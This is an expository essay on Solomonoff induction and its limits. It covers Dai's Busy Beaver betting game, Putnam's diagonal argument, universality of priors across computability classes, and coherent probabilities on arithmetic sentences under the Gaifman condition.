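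The bound shows that he was right. A predictor that gives each bit probability 1/2 loses 1 bit per round. The Solomonoff predictor gives the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit per round. By the bound, its total loss after n rounds is at most n + c, where c is log(1/w) for the coin-toss hypothesis, so its losses above 1 bit per round add up to at most c. If it gives the actual bit probability 1/2 − d, its extra loss in that round is at least 2.88 × d, so the sum of the d's over the whole infinite sequence is at most about 0.35 × c. If c = 10, that sum is less than 3.5.

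The predictor is thus wrong in every round, but only slightly. The post on whether Solomonoff always wins compares three games that score such errors differently.

| Game | Can a computable player beat the Solomonoff predictor without limit? |
|---|---|
| State a probability and score its logarithm | No, only by an added constant |
| Bet any part of your money on the next bit at even odds, without going into debt | No, only by a constant factor |
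| Name the next bit and win or lose 1 dollar | Yes |

The second game is the first in another form. Suppose a player starts with 1 dollar and, before each bit, bets all the money, split between 0 and 1 in proportion to the predictor's probabilities. The money on the correct bit doubles, and the player loses the rest. After n bits, the player has 2^n times the probability the predictor gave to the whole string, so dominance guarantees the Solomonoff player at least a fixed fraction of what any computable rival has.

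On the adversarial sequence, the same calculation limits what any rival can win. The Solomonoff predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), so its fortune never exceeds 1 dollar, and a rival with weight w never has more than 1/w dollars. Since no program can increase its fortune without limit by exploiting a pattern, the sequence must contain about as many 0s as 1s. After a million rounds of the third game, the program that always predicts 0 has roughly broken even, and the Solomonoff player has lost a million dollars.

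One commenter complained that the third game is unfair because it turns tiny errors into whole dollars. The post's author replied that life sometimes forces a choice too. A player who must choose can do better by randomizing. When c = 10, a player who guesses each bit at random, using the predictor's probabilities, can expect the number of correct guesses to fall at most 3.5 short of half the rounds. Another commenter extended this to any game with bounded payoffs by proposing a random mixture of all computable strategies that shifts towards those that have done well. The standard theorems about such mixtures allow the shortfall to grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round still tends to zero. Randomizing doesn't help if the adversary can see the random choice before supplying the bit.

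Yudkowsky thought that environments this hostile were exceptional. The post objects that calling them rare requires a prior over uncomputable environments, which the Solomonoff prior does not provide. Dai's Berry argument is a reason to doubt that a fully general prior of this kind exists. The objection is fair, but the example doesn't support widening the hypothesis space. An adversary with enough computing power could do the same thing to any predictor that predicts bits by a fixed rule, whatever hypotheses it considered.

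### The Busy Beaver game

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case, and Dai found one that needs no adversary. It uses the Busy Beaver function, BB(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. A Turing machine is a simple idealized computer that writes on a tape. BB(n) is the largest number of 1s that a machine with n internal states and the symbols 0 and 1 can leave on the tape if it starts on all 0s and eventually stops. The first five values are 1, 4, 6, 13 and 4,098, and the function eventually outgrows every function that a program can calculate. A program that could calculate an upper limit on BB(n) for every n could be used to solve the halting problem.

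The game uses BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. For each value, write that many 1s and then a single 0. The sequence begins

1 0 1111 0 1111111111111 0 …

and continues with BB(8) 1s. In each round the player chooses between two bets:

- A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0, and nothing otherwise.
- A bet on 1 pays 1/2^100 whatever the next bit is.

A person who knows the rule can win the 0s in rounds 2, 7 and 21. After that, they should always take the sure payoff. Anyone who kept betting on 0 until the next 0 arrived would give up BB(8)/2^100 to win 1, and BB(8) is vastly larger than 2^100. The person can prove this without being able to calculate BB(8), and the same reasoning applies to every later 0.

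Dai expected an agent using the Solomonoff predictor to keep making the mistake of betting on 0 in every round that takes fewer than 100 bits to describe from the history. Suppose the agent has just seen the end of a run of BB(2^n) 1s. Some programs that fit the data so far will put the next 0 at an easily described round, such as the one that makes the next run exactly twice as long as the last. If that description takes 20 bits, the predictor gives a 0 in that round a probability of about 2^(−20). A bet on 0 is then worth about 2^80 times as much as the sure payoff, so the agent takes it.

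For large n, these bets all fail. Suppose 100 extra bits were enough to calculate BB(2^(n+1)) from BB(2^n). We could then build a machine that runs the record-holder with 2^n states, uses its output and the extra bits to calculate BB(2^(n+1)), and prints one more 1 than that. This machine needs 2^n states plus a fixed number for the other steps. For large n, that is fewer than 2^(n+1) states, yet the machine beats the record for 2^(n+1) states, which is impossible.

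### What the game shows about the bound

Dai concluded that the Solomonoff agent does infinitely worse than a computable human. This doesn't contradict the log-loss bound, which compares the Solomonoff predictor only with computable methods of assigning probabilities. No program can calculate the human's distribution, which gives probability 1 to the correct bit in every round.

The person's strategy of always betting on 1, on the other hand, is trivially computable. But a good betting strategy need not correspond to good probabilities. If the bets expressed certainty that the next bit is 1, the log-loss would be infinite at the next 0. In this game, missing a 0 loses the bettor only 1, however surprising the 0 is. Keeping some probability on many possible places for the next 0 improves the Solomonoff predictor's log-loss, but acting on those probabilities hurts its score in the game.

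The loss is also much smaller than "infinitely worse" suggests. The agent forgoes 2^(−100) on each failed bet, and fewer than 2^100 rounds have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so by Dai's own count it gives up less than 1 unit between one 0 and the next. Over the same stretch, both players collect about BB(2^(n+1))/2^100 from the sure payoff. Even if the gap between their totals grows without limit, it shrinks towards zero as a share of their winnings.

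Dai did not prove that the failed bets go on forever, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. After many 0s, a program could use the fact that no 0 ever comes at an easily described round. It can search for short, quick descriptions of the current round and lower its probability of a 0 if it finds one. It would then have lower log-loss than programs that keep expecting 0s in those rounds, and so would gain weight relative to them. The predictor might learn to stop making these bets.

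Dai anticipated the complaint that the agent's losses become too rare. He replaced the Busy Beaver numbers with a slower sequence S, in which each term is the smallest integer that takes more than 100 bits to describe, even given the earlier terms. However, this seems to remove the person's advantage. The weights 2^(−length) of all self-delimiting descriptions add up to no more than 1, so at most 2^100 integers can have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer. No term of S is larger than 2^100, so a player who always takes the sure payoff earns at most about 1 for each 0 in the sequence, and a player who always bets on 0 earns the same amount.

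Dai may have intended each term to be larger than the one before. If so, by the same count, each term exceeds the last by at most 2^100. A program could take the sure payoff until the current run is as long as the previous one, then bet on 0 until the 0 arrives. It would forgo at most 1 unit each time and win 1, so it would do at least about as well as someone who always took the sure payoff.

The problem here is that Dai approximates the predictor's probability of a continuation as 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the continuation's shortest description given the history. Hutter warns that this approximation can fail when data arrive bit by bit. In the slower game, the predictor has to learn only once what range the next 0 falls in, but each new description of a round must repeat that information.

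Dai's comparison also gives the person extra information, because the person knows the rule and the predictor sees only the bits. No observer could infer the rule from three 0s followed by more 1s than anyone could ever count. If the game came with written instructions, the prior would include programs that read them and reason as the person does. But the sure payoff is so small that, in a round with a 20-bit description, the agent would keep betting on 0 until those programs outweighed the rest by a factor of about 2^80.

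### Choosing without calculating

An agent can sometimes prove that one option is better than another without being able to calculate the value of either. This general point behind the game holds up better than the game itself. In Dai's example, someone believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The bet is worth BB(101)/BB(100). Nobody can write that number down, but it is more than 1 because BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the person should choose the bet over a sure payoff of 1.

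Dai argued that "1/BB(100)" should count as a real belief, since the person reasons with it and acts on it. He accepted Yudkowsky's bound only for methods that write their probabilities as ordinary numbers. If players may write them symbolically, a person can state that the probability of a 1 is the nth digit of Ω, and a referee with a halting oracle would score the prediction as perfect. (The statement wouldn't tell the person which way to bet.)

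The post on the three games answers that, for any notation the players use, one can form a mixture of all the consistent methods it can express, and the proof of the bound applies to that mixture unchanged. This is correct, but it largely concedes Dai's point, because the new mixture includes uncomputable hypotheses.

Yudkowsky asked whether Dai wanted to add inconsistent probabilities to the prior. Demski suggested that Dai's proposal was better understood as adding incompletely specified ones. A distribution defined with the Busy Beaver function has a definite value everywhere, but the agent's logic can prove only some facts about it. Demski found it hard to see how the agent would act on such a distribution, since it doesn't know how much any option is worth. Dai replied that the agent only needs to know which option is worth more.

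Often the agent will be unable to prove which option is better. Dai admitted that it could not rank such options, and that choosing between them would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which he did not have. This is a serious gap. If the bet on 0 paid some number that the agent could not prove to be larger or smaller than BB(100), it could not use its symbolic belief to choose. An agent with ordinary numerical probabilities could still choose, though perhaps badly.

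A few days later Dai noticed that Schmidhuber had already designed something similar, called a Gödel machine. It starts with an initial strategy, searches for a proof that changing its own program would increase its expected total reward, and makes the change when it finds one. Its assumptions about the world are axioms, which serve as a prior, and the proofs can establish that one program is better than another without calculating the value of either. Such a machine could in principle switch to "always bet on 1" in the Busy Beaver game if its axioms described the game.

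Dai thought that Schmidhuber's machine should also make changes that are probably improvements, even if it cannot prove that they are, because people manage to act under mathematical uncertainty. He also doubted that the machine's axioms could express all our prior beliefs. Schmidhuber had written that any such assumptions can be formalized, but Dai saw no way to formalize the assumption that the world probably has a short mathematical description, if "mathematical" covers more than programs.

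The Gödel machine illustrates what a computable agent could gain from uncomputable hypotheses. Everything it does is computable, including its search for proofs, so a prior over programs already covers its behaviour. An uncomputable distribution adds a reason to prefer one program to another. An agent that ranks its options only by expected value under the Solomonoff prior would not act on such a reason, even if it could predict what an agent that did would do.

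### Convergence in everyday life

*The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (Demski, 2009) argues that people rely on uncomputable models all the time. Its examples include a soap bubble that smooths out small dents, a drop of water that pulls itself back together, and a grasshopper whose metabolism keeps its body in balance. Each is a stable pattern in the behaviour of smaller parts, and within limits it returns to the same state after a disturbance. Demski calls such states convergent and thinks we treat them as solid things.

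Deciding whether a process will ever settle down is harder than deciding whether a program will halt. The claim "there is a step after which the output never changes" needs two quantifiers, where halting needs only one, so even a halting oracle cannot decide every claim of this kind. Demski concludes that when we treat the world as a collection of stable objects, we view it through a model that is uncomputable, and "doubly so".

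In Demski's account, we cope with this by rarely asking the hard question. We assume that what has been stable will stay stable, and learn from experience where that assumption fails. Often we don't know how the underlying parts behave, so we start from the stable object and ask what could produce it. Convergence is still a useful idea because it sums up many separate questions about what state the object will be in at particular times.

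Demski thought the argument's weakest point was that we usually care whether something settles quickly, and a program can check whether a process settles within a given time by running it. But that can take more work than reasoning about convergence in general, so Demski still thought the uncomputable idea was worth keeping. Demski also noted that a bubble has to recover from outside disturbances, whereas a program's output settles or fails to settle by itself.

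The argument explains well why a reasoner with limited time would use concepts that go beyond what it can compute. A physicist can prove that a system is stable instead of running a long simulation, and a mathematician can prove that a program never stops instead of running it. But Yudkowsky's reply still applies, because the physicist's reasoning is a finite process that a program could carry out, and the Solomonoff prior includes that program. The ideal predictor has unlimited time, so it gains nothing from a shortcut. An agent with limited computing power can gain a lot, but it needs a language in which it can state and prove facts about convergence, and first-order arithmetic is already such a language.

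Demski's earlier post *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* (2007) makes a related case for models we can define but not compute. Its example is the set of all numbers that programs smaller than 100 kilobytes can print. Running every such program would never yield a finished list, because of the halting problem. Physicists and mathematicians routinely use definitions like this, so Demski thought an AI should be able to use them too.

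The Solomonoff prior is itself an example. Demski found it ironic that an AI whose models all had to be programs could not understand the theory behind its own design, whereas an AI that could use any model expressible in formal logic could. This overstates the contrast if "understand" means being able to discuss the theory and prove theorems about it, since some programs in the first AI's prior do that. But the first AI cannot adopt "the next bit is whichever one the Solomonoff predictor assigns the lower probability" as a hypothesis about its data, even though this completely describes the adversarial sequence that it mispredicts at every step.

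## Is there a widest possible hypothesis space?

If an agent can't adopt a hypothesis because no program expresses it, the obvious fix is to allow programs that run on stronger machines. Suppose we give every program in the Solomonoff prior access to a halting oracle and still weight the programs by length. A short program can now express the hypothesis that the aliens' box answers halting questions correctly. That hypothesis therefore starts with a positive probability, and an agent that tests the box can come to believe it.

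However, none of these stronger programs can solve the halting problem for programs of their own kind, for the same reason that no ordinary program can solve the ordinary halting problem. A box that answers these harder halting questions therefore has probability zero. Dai pointed out in 2005 that the same thing happens whatever type of computer the prior uses.

Logic gives the agent no reason to rule out the stronger box. Ord and Kieu argue in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that diagonal proofs lead to a contradiction only if a type of machine can solve the halting problem for machines of its own type. We could mix the priors for all the finite levels, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the mixture would still give probability zero to a box that decides every sentence of arithmetic, because that box is stronger than every finite level.

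### Dai's set-theoretic prior

Dai proposed skipping the hierarchy of machines and using descriptions in the language of set theory. Longer descriptions add less to an object's probability, as in the second-order prior he discussed in 2012, whether or not a program could find the object. (The weights add up to no more than 1 if every description ends with a stop symbol that appears nowhere else.) Set theory can define the answers of a halting oracle, the answers at every higher level and the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, so all the boxes above have positive probability.

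The prior is well defined only if each string describes a definite object, and whether a string does so can depend on any question in set theory. Consider the string "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". Dai accepted that we may have no way to find out which digit it describes. He compared this to not knowing whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. An agent may have to decide whether to look for a fast algorithm without knowing whether one exists. But the comparison works only if the continuum hypothesis is either true or false. If it is indeterminate, there is no fact about which digit the string describes.

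Whether this string is 0 or 1 barely changes the probability of either, because both have much shorter descriptions that supply almost all of it. But we can ask the same question about larger infinite sizes. Let the nth bit of an infinite string be 1 exactly when no size lies strictly between aleph-n and the number of subsets of a set that size. This description is short, so whichever string it describes gets substantial weight. William Easton's work on forcing, published in 1970, implies that the bits can follow any pattern we choose. The string could be all 1s in one universe of sets, and in another it could be a string that has no description shorter than a million symbols in the first.

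Someone who believes in a single universe of sets can say that only one of the resulting priors is correct, even if nobody can calculate it. On Hamkins's multiverse view, each universe has its own set-theoretic prior, and Dai's definition does not specify which one to use.

### A device that decides the prior's own language

Even if set theory is fully determinate, this prior leaves something out. Dai's example is a device that correctly decides every sentence of set theory. Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth implies that the language of set theory cannot describe it:

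1. Suppose a formula D(s) describes the device, so that D(s) holds exactly when the device prints "true" for sentence number s.
2. Gödel's coding techniques give a sentence G, with number g, that is true exactly when D(g) is false.
3. If the device prints "true" for G, then D(g) holds and G is false. If it prints "false", then D(g) fails and G is true. Either way, the device is wrong about G.

A device that is right about every sentence therefore has no description in the language, and the prior gives it probability zero. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai made the same argument against a prior based on second-order logic. He thinks we would give a small but positive probability to the aliens' claim to have such a device.

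As with the halting oracle, the agent could still predict the device very well. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences with any fixed number of alternating quantifiers, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) note in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, and set theory can do the same for its own sentences. The length of the definition grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantifiers. A sentence of m symbols has fewer than m quantifiers, so a description of length roughly proportional to m gives every correct answer for sentences of up to m symbols. The number of those sentences grows exponentially with m, so the agent's total log-loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, although the agent can never believe that the device is always right.

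### The first very improbable object

Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number not definable in fewer than twenty words". That phrase has only eleven words, yet it seems to define the number.

For any prior P over an infinite list of objects, let x be the first object whose probability is less than 1/3^^^3. (3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below.) Such an object must exist, because at most 3^^^3 objects can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or more. Dai argues that P is not universal, because x has a short description and a universal prior should therefore give it a much higher probability than P does.

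Several commenters on Dai's 2012 post objected that the description of x mentions P, so it is only as short as the description of P. Whether the argument succeeds depends on whether P can be described in the language that sets the weights:

- If a program can compute P, it can also find x. P then gives almost no probability to an object that a fairly short program can print. If the program for P is long, we can use a much smaller threshold, such as 1/3^^^10, which takes hardly any more symbols to write.
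- No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so there need not be a short program that prints x. The argument doesn't show that this prior breaks its own rule.
- If set theory could define Dai's set-theoretic prior, it could also describe x in perhaps a few hundred symbols. The prior would then have to give x far more than 1/3^^^3, which is a contradiction. Set theory therefore cannot define this prior.

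The size of 3^^^3 also makes the problem look worse than it is. Suppose x is the first string of bits, in order of length, to which the Solomonoff prior gives a probability below 2^(−1000). No more than 2^1000 strings can have a higher probability, so x has at most 1,000 bits. If the prior can be defined in arithmetic in 300 bits, an agent that weights arithmetical descriptions would give x a probability of roughly 2^(−300). If aliens handed us x, the Solomonoff predictor would lose about 700 bits more than that agent. But it would do hardly any worse than someone who treated the bits as coin tosses, and no program could confirm that the string was x.

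### A prior that P does not dominate

Demski doubted that description length alone should determine probability, and asked whether the paradox needed that assumption. Dai replied with a version of the paradox that uses only dominance. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, let x_n be the first object with P(x_n) < 1/3^^^n. A new prior P′ gives x_n the probability 1/3^n and every other object x the probability c × P(x), with c chosen to make the total 1.

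The definition needs a small repair, because the same object may be x_n for several values of n. P′ should use the smallest. If P gives some object probability zero, it already fails to dominate any prior that gives that object a positive probability. Otherwise, each object is x_n for only finitely many n, because 1/3^^^n eventually falls below the object's probability under P, so there are infinitely many different x_n.

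The rest of the argument then works:

1. The probabilities 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on add up to 1/2, so P′ has at least 1/2 left for the other objects. P gives all the x_n together less than 0.34, so there are other objects to receive it, and c lies between 1/2 and about 1.5.
2. P′ gives x_2 a probability of at least 1/9, while P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion. For x_3 the figures are 1/27 and 1/3^^^3. The ratio grows without limit, so P does not dominate P′.
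3. The definition of P′ uses only P, arithmetic and the phrase "the first object such that". Anyone who can define P can therefore define P′ with a few more symbols.

Dai placed P′ at most one level above P in Tarski's hierarchy, where each language can define truth for the language below, but P′ is often on the same level as P. If a formula of arithmetic defines P, another formula of arithmetic defines P′, and the same is true of set theory. So neither language can define a prior that dominates every prior it can define. An agent could switch to the average of P and P′, which dominates both, but the construction applies to that average too.

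### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam had made a similar argument about prediction in 1963. He was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to find a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018), Putnam took Carnap to be designing a universal learning machine. Putnam asked for a method that a program can carry out and that eventually detects every computable pattern, and he proved that no method meets both conditions.

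Laplace's rule of succession shows how the proof works. After t bits, the rule gives a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1)/(t + 2) that the next bit is 1. We construct a sequence by always choosing the less probable bit, or 1 if there is a tie. The first bit is a tie, so we write 1. The rule now gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so we write 0, which produces another tie. The result is 101010…, which a very short program can print, but Laplace's rule never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half.

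For any computable predictor, we can likewise write a program that calculates the predictor's probabilities and outputs the less likely bit at each step. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. In Dai's 2009 example, the adversary fools the Solomonoff predictor in the same way, but needs a hypercomputer because that predictor is not computable.

Sterkenburg shows that the argument also limits how nearly computable the Solomonoff predictor could be. A program can approximate the Solomonoff prior M(x) from below, with estimates that only rise, but no program can approximate the predictor's probabilities this way, so the predictor is only limit-computable. Suppose a program could. It could then write 1s until it found that the predictor gave another 1 a probability above one half, write a 0, and repeat this forever. It would always get to the next 0, because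 the predictor eventually learns any sequence that finishes with endless 1s. The program would thus print a computable sequence that the predictor never learned, which contradicts the fact that the predictor learns every computable sequence.

Sterkenburg considers whether we could accept all limit-computable methods and look for the best one. Putnam's construction also works against these methods if it can use a halting oracle, and with stronger oracles it works at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. He concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction. Approximating the Solomonoff predictor doesn't avoid this result, because if a program decides when to stop calculating and make a prediction, Putnam's argument applies to the whole method.

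### Which classes contain a universal prior

Hutter notes that for every countable class of priors, there is a mixture that dominates all its members. But the mixture may be harder to compute than anything in the class. He worked out when this happens for several kinds of computability, and Schmidhuber studied another class.

| Class | Contains a member that dominates the whole class? |
|---|---|
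| Distributions that a program can compute | No |
| Semimeasures that a program can approximate from below | Yes, the Solomonoff prior |
| Schmidhuber's "cumulatively enumerable" semimeasures | Yes |
| Limit-computable semimeasures | No |
| Priors definable in arithmetic, or in set theory | No, by Dai's construction |

The class that contains the Solomonoff prior has a universal member because, as Leonid Levin showed, a program can list every semimeasure in the class. Hutter (2005) discusses this theorem in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. The estimates of each semimeasure's probabilities only rise, so the program can freeze any candidate whose estimates are about to violate the definition of a semimeasure. This doesn't work for limit-computable semimeasures, whose estimates can rise or fall at any stage. Schmidhuber proves in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*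 that no program can tell which programs' outputs eventually settle, even if it can revise its answer a finite number of times.

Schmidhuber also gives Hutter's proof that no limit-computable prior P dominates all the others. Hutter divides the objects into blocks, with at least 2n objects in the nth block. The least probable object in that block has at most 1/(2n) of the block's total probability. A new prior Q gives this object n times its old probability and gives the rest of the block nothing. Q therefore uses no more than half the total probability, but it exceeds P by a factor of n somewhere in the nth block, for every n. Keeping Q limit-computable is difficult because the object that seems least probable may keep changing as the estimates of P change. Hutter therefore keeps earlier values of Q until the estimates have changed by a factor of about two. Dai's construction doesn't do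 this, so its prior may be harder to compute than P.

The Solomonoff prior is not the widest that a program can approximate. Schmidhuber's own class is wider. Its hypotheses are machines that can revise what they have already printed, as long as the output never moves backwards in alphabetical order. Such a machine can change 0100 to 0110, but not the reverse. One of these machines prints the complete answers to the halting problem by starting with 0s and changing the nth bit to 1 if program n stops. Another prints the digits of Chaitin's Ω, which is possible because the running total for Ω only rises. The universal prior for this class is still limit-computable, and it gives both of these infinite strings positive probability. If scientists put their questions to the aliens' box in a fixed order, the total log-loss of an agent with this prior would be bounded.

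However, because the order of the alphabet matters, whether the agent can believe in the oracle depends on which symbol stands for "stops". Suppose the box prints 0 for "stops" and 1 for "never stops". Then no machine in the class can print the complete string of answers. If one could, a program could combine it with the machine for the original string to get estimates that rise towards the answers and estimates that fall towards them, which would be enough to solve the halting problem. Schmidhuber proved that every string with positive probability under his prior has a finite program for a machine in this class, so the reversed answers have probability zero.

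A designer could fix this by averaging the prior with a copy that swaps 0 and 1. The average is still limit-computable, and it dominates more priors than Schmidhuber's does. Hutter observes that there is no largest class that a limit-computable prior dominates. For any such prior, his proof gives another limit-computable prior that the first does not dominate, and the average of the two dominates both.

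### Whether the missing device is conceivable

In the discussion of Dai's 2012 post, Yudkowsky argued that we should regard a device that decides every truth as inconceivable, not just improbable. If the device is part of the universe and answers every question about the universe correctly, we can ask it whether it will answer "No" to this very question. Neither "Yes" nor "No" would be correct, so no consistent universe contains the device, and the agent is right to give it probability zero.

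Dai answered that his device decides only the sentences of one logic, and that those sentences can't describe the device. This seems right, because the contradiction in Tarski's argument appears only if the language can describe the device, much as Ord and Kieu's contradiction appears only if a machine solves its own halting problem. A universe that contains the device can be consistent, but describing that universe requires a richer language.

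Yudkowsky then suggested a device that the agent could describe. The designer chooses a second-order set theory, ST, and the device prints "true" for a sentence if every set, taken as a model, satisfies it. Dai tested this idea on the sentence "the axioms of ST are false". If ST is true of the whole universe of sets but no single set is large enough to satisfy it, then the sentence is false. Every set still satisfies the sentence, so Yudkowsky's device would print "true", while Dai's would print "false".

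Yudkowsky objected that some sets may be large enough to satisfy ST. That would solve the problem for this sentence, but by Tarski's theorem, any substitute for truth that the language can define will give the wrong answer for some other sentence.

Other commenters denied that short uncomputable descriptions deserve any weight. One thought the Berry argument was a better reason to give x a low probability than a high one. Dai asked how we could rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Another commenter replied that such a device would refute the Church–Turing thesis, and that we should then redefine "computable" to include its output. People could do that, but an agent with a fixed prior over programs, the kind Dai was criticizing, could not.

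### Climbing the hierarchy

Dai wanted an induction method that, for any formal language, gives a positive probability to a device that decides all its sentences. Failing that, he wanted a principled reason why such devices should have probability zero. One reply was that the phrase "any formal language" causes the trouble. If we specify a set of languages, no language in the set can define truth for all of them, so we can always add another. Philosophers call such a collection indefinitely extensible.

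Demski drew a similar conclusion in 2009. He suspected that Dai's "first object with a tiny probability" was ill-defined because it referred to every level of Tarski's hierarchy at once. Dai replied that for any particular P, the object is at most one level above P. Demski agreed that this makes it easy to defeat any well-defined candidate, and said that on this approach a universal prior would not be well defined.

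Demski also considered theories of truth like Saul Kripke's, in which "this sentence is false" is neither true nor false. Semimeasures avoid Putnam's argument in a similar way, since they can leave some probability unassigned where a computable distribution would have to assign all of it. But Demski complained that theories like Kripke's still cannot express everything about themselves, which he had wanted a universal language to do.

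If a program determines when an agent moves from a modest language to a richer one in response to evidence, and how much weight the new hypotheses get, then the agent as a whole is a computable predictor. Putnam's construction then gives a computable sequence that the agent never learns. If the program has an oracle, there is still a sequence the agent never learns, but it is harder to compute. A designer who knows the rule for adding hypotheses could also have included them all in the prior from the start.

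The agent could go further only if new languages came from outside the rule, for example from people who invent a concept its designer never anticipated. Its hypothesis space would then no longer be fixed, and the log-loss bound would no longer give a guarantee in advance, because a hypothesis that nobody has yet formulated has no initial weight.

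## Can an agent assign coherent probabilities to the sentences of a rich logic?

The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to data, so it cannot represent a belief such as "this box is a halting oracle". An agent could instead assign probabilities to sentences. Mercier and colleagues start from two conditions that Putnam set for such a scheme. The language must be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, so it should at least contain arithmetic. The probabilities must also be accessible, ideally to a program.

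An agent's probabilities for sentences are coherent only if they respect which sentences follow from which. The Solomonoff prior doesn't ensure this if the agent numbers all the sentences and uses the prior to predict their truth values as a string of bits. Demski explains in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) that nothing in the prior connects the bits to logic, so after learning that A is true, the agent would still give some probability to "not A".

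### Coherence

Take a theory such as Peano arithmetic. An assignment of probabilities P is coherent with the theory if it obeys two rules:

- If the theory proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Other rules of probability follow. The theory proves "A or not A", so P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If the theory proves that A implies B, then A and "not B" exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not B) ≤ 1, and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

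Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over complete theories. A complete theory here is a consistent extension of the original theory that settles every sentence, and P(A) is the total probability of the complete theories that contain A. For example, Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so it has a complete extension that contains "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and another that contains the negation. An agent that starts from Peano arithmetic and puts half its probability on each is coherent, and it assigns probability 1/2 to the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

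### What the Gaifman condition adds

The Gaifman condition is a further rule about quantifiers:

P(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n))

Equivalently, the probability that every number has F is the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have it.

Let F(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic". Checking a single number is a routine calculation, so Peano arithmetic proves every instance. An agent coherent with Peano arithmetic therefore gives probability 1 to F(0), to "F(0) and F(1)", and to every longer conjunction of this kind. The limit is 1, so under the Gaifman condition the agent must be certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The agent that gave consistency a probability of 1/2 breaks the condition, because it is certain that none of 0, 1, 2, ... is an exception but still thinks there may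 be one. That exception would have to be one of the extra numbers in a nonstandard model.

The condition also affects learning from examples, a subject that Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) treat in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. Suppose an agent numbers the ravens it meets. By Bayes' theorem,

P(all ravens are black | the first n are black) = P(all ravens are black) / P(the first n are black)

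Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.01 that all ravens are black. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.01 as n grows, so the agent's confidence that all ravens are black, after seeing n black ones, rises towards 1. Now suppose the agent gives another 0.01 to theories in which every numbered raven is black but some raven without a number is not. The probability that the first n ravens are all black then never falls below 0.02, so the agent's confidence never rises above 1/2, however many black ravens it sees.

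The Gaifman condition is not enough for learning. An agent that treats each raven's colour as the toss of a fair coin satisfies it, but gives "all ravens are black" probability zero. After seeing a billion black ravens, this agent is still certain that a non-black raven exists, and gives the next raven a 50% chance of being black. To learn the general claim, an agent must also start by giving it a positive probability.

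### Certainty about every truth of arithmetic

The Gaifman condition looks like a modest rule about limits. But Mercier and colleagues prove that in arithmetic it leaves the agent no freedom at all. If P is coherent with Peano arithmetic and satisfies the condition, then P gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the standard numbers and 0 to every sentence that is false of them. The proof works its way up the arithmetical hierarchy:

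1. Peano arithmetic can prove or refute by calculation any sentence that needs only finitely many checks, such as "no number below 1,000 has F" for a simple F. By coherence, each of these sentences has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Suppose P is right about every sentence up to some level, and consider "some number has F", where F belongs to that level. If the sentence is true, then some particular number k has F, so P(F(k)) = 1. The sentence follows from F(k), so it has probability 1 too.
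3. If the sentence is false, then F(0), F(1) and all the other instances have probability 0. So does "F(0) or … or F(n)" for every n. By the Gaifman condition, "some number has F" has probability 0.
4. "Every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so P is right about it as well.

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines P. No program can compute P or approach it through successive guesses, even with a halting oracle or an oracle from any higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The agent also has nothing to learn about arithmetic, because conditioning on a newly proved theorem cannot change probabilities that are already 0 or 1.

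Gaifman and Marc Snir knew this in 1982, when they developed the framework that Mercier and colleagues criticize. In their models the numbers are always the standard ones, and only the "empirical" symbols, such as a predicate for black ravens, vary. Anyone who fixes the numbers this way must accept the Gaifman condition. Gaifman and Snir pointed out that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, such as "raven 3 is black and raven 5 is not", determine all the others. They proposed calling a prior definable if a formula defines its values on those sentences.

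Mercier and colleagues object that the simple sentences contain no arithmetic except numerals, so the proposal leaves out what made the language rich. This is a good objection if the agent is supposed to reason about arithmetic, but the proposal does describe how priors over data work. For example, an agent that treats its data as fair coin tosses can easily compute the probability of any finite string. Those probabilities also determine the probability that "for every n, the nth bit is 1 exactly when program n stops", which is zero. The agent's predictions are computable even though its probabilities for most sentences about the data are not.

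### Probabilities without the condition

If an agent only has to be coherent, a limit-computable prior is possible. Mercier and colleagues build one with a method that logicians use to complete theories. The method goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless Peano arithmetic and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. A halting oracle can determine whether a search for a refutation will ever succeed, so an ordinary program can make guesses about each sentence that eventually settle on the right answer. The prior gives every accepted sentence probability 1 and every other sentence 0. This prior is coherent, but some of the accepted sentences must be false of the standard numbers, since otherwise a formula of arithmetic would define arithmetical truth.

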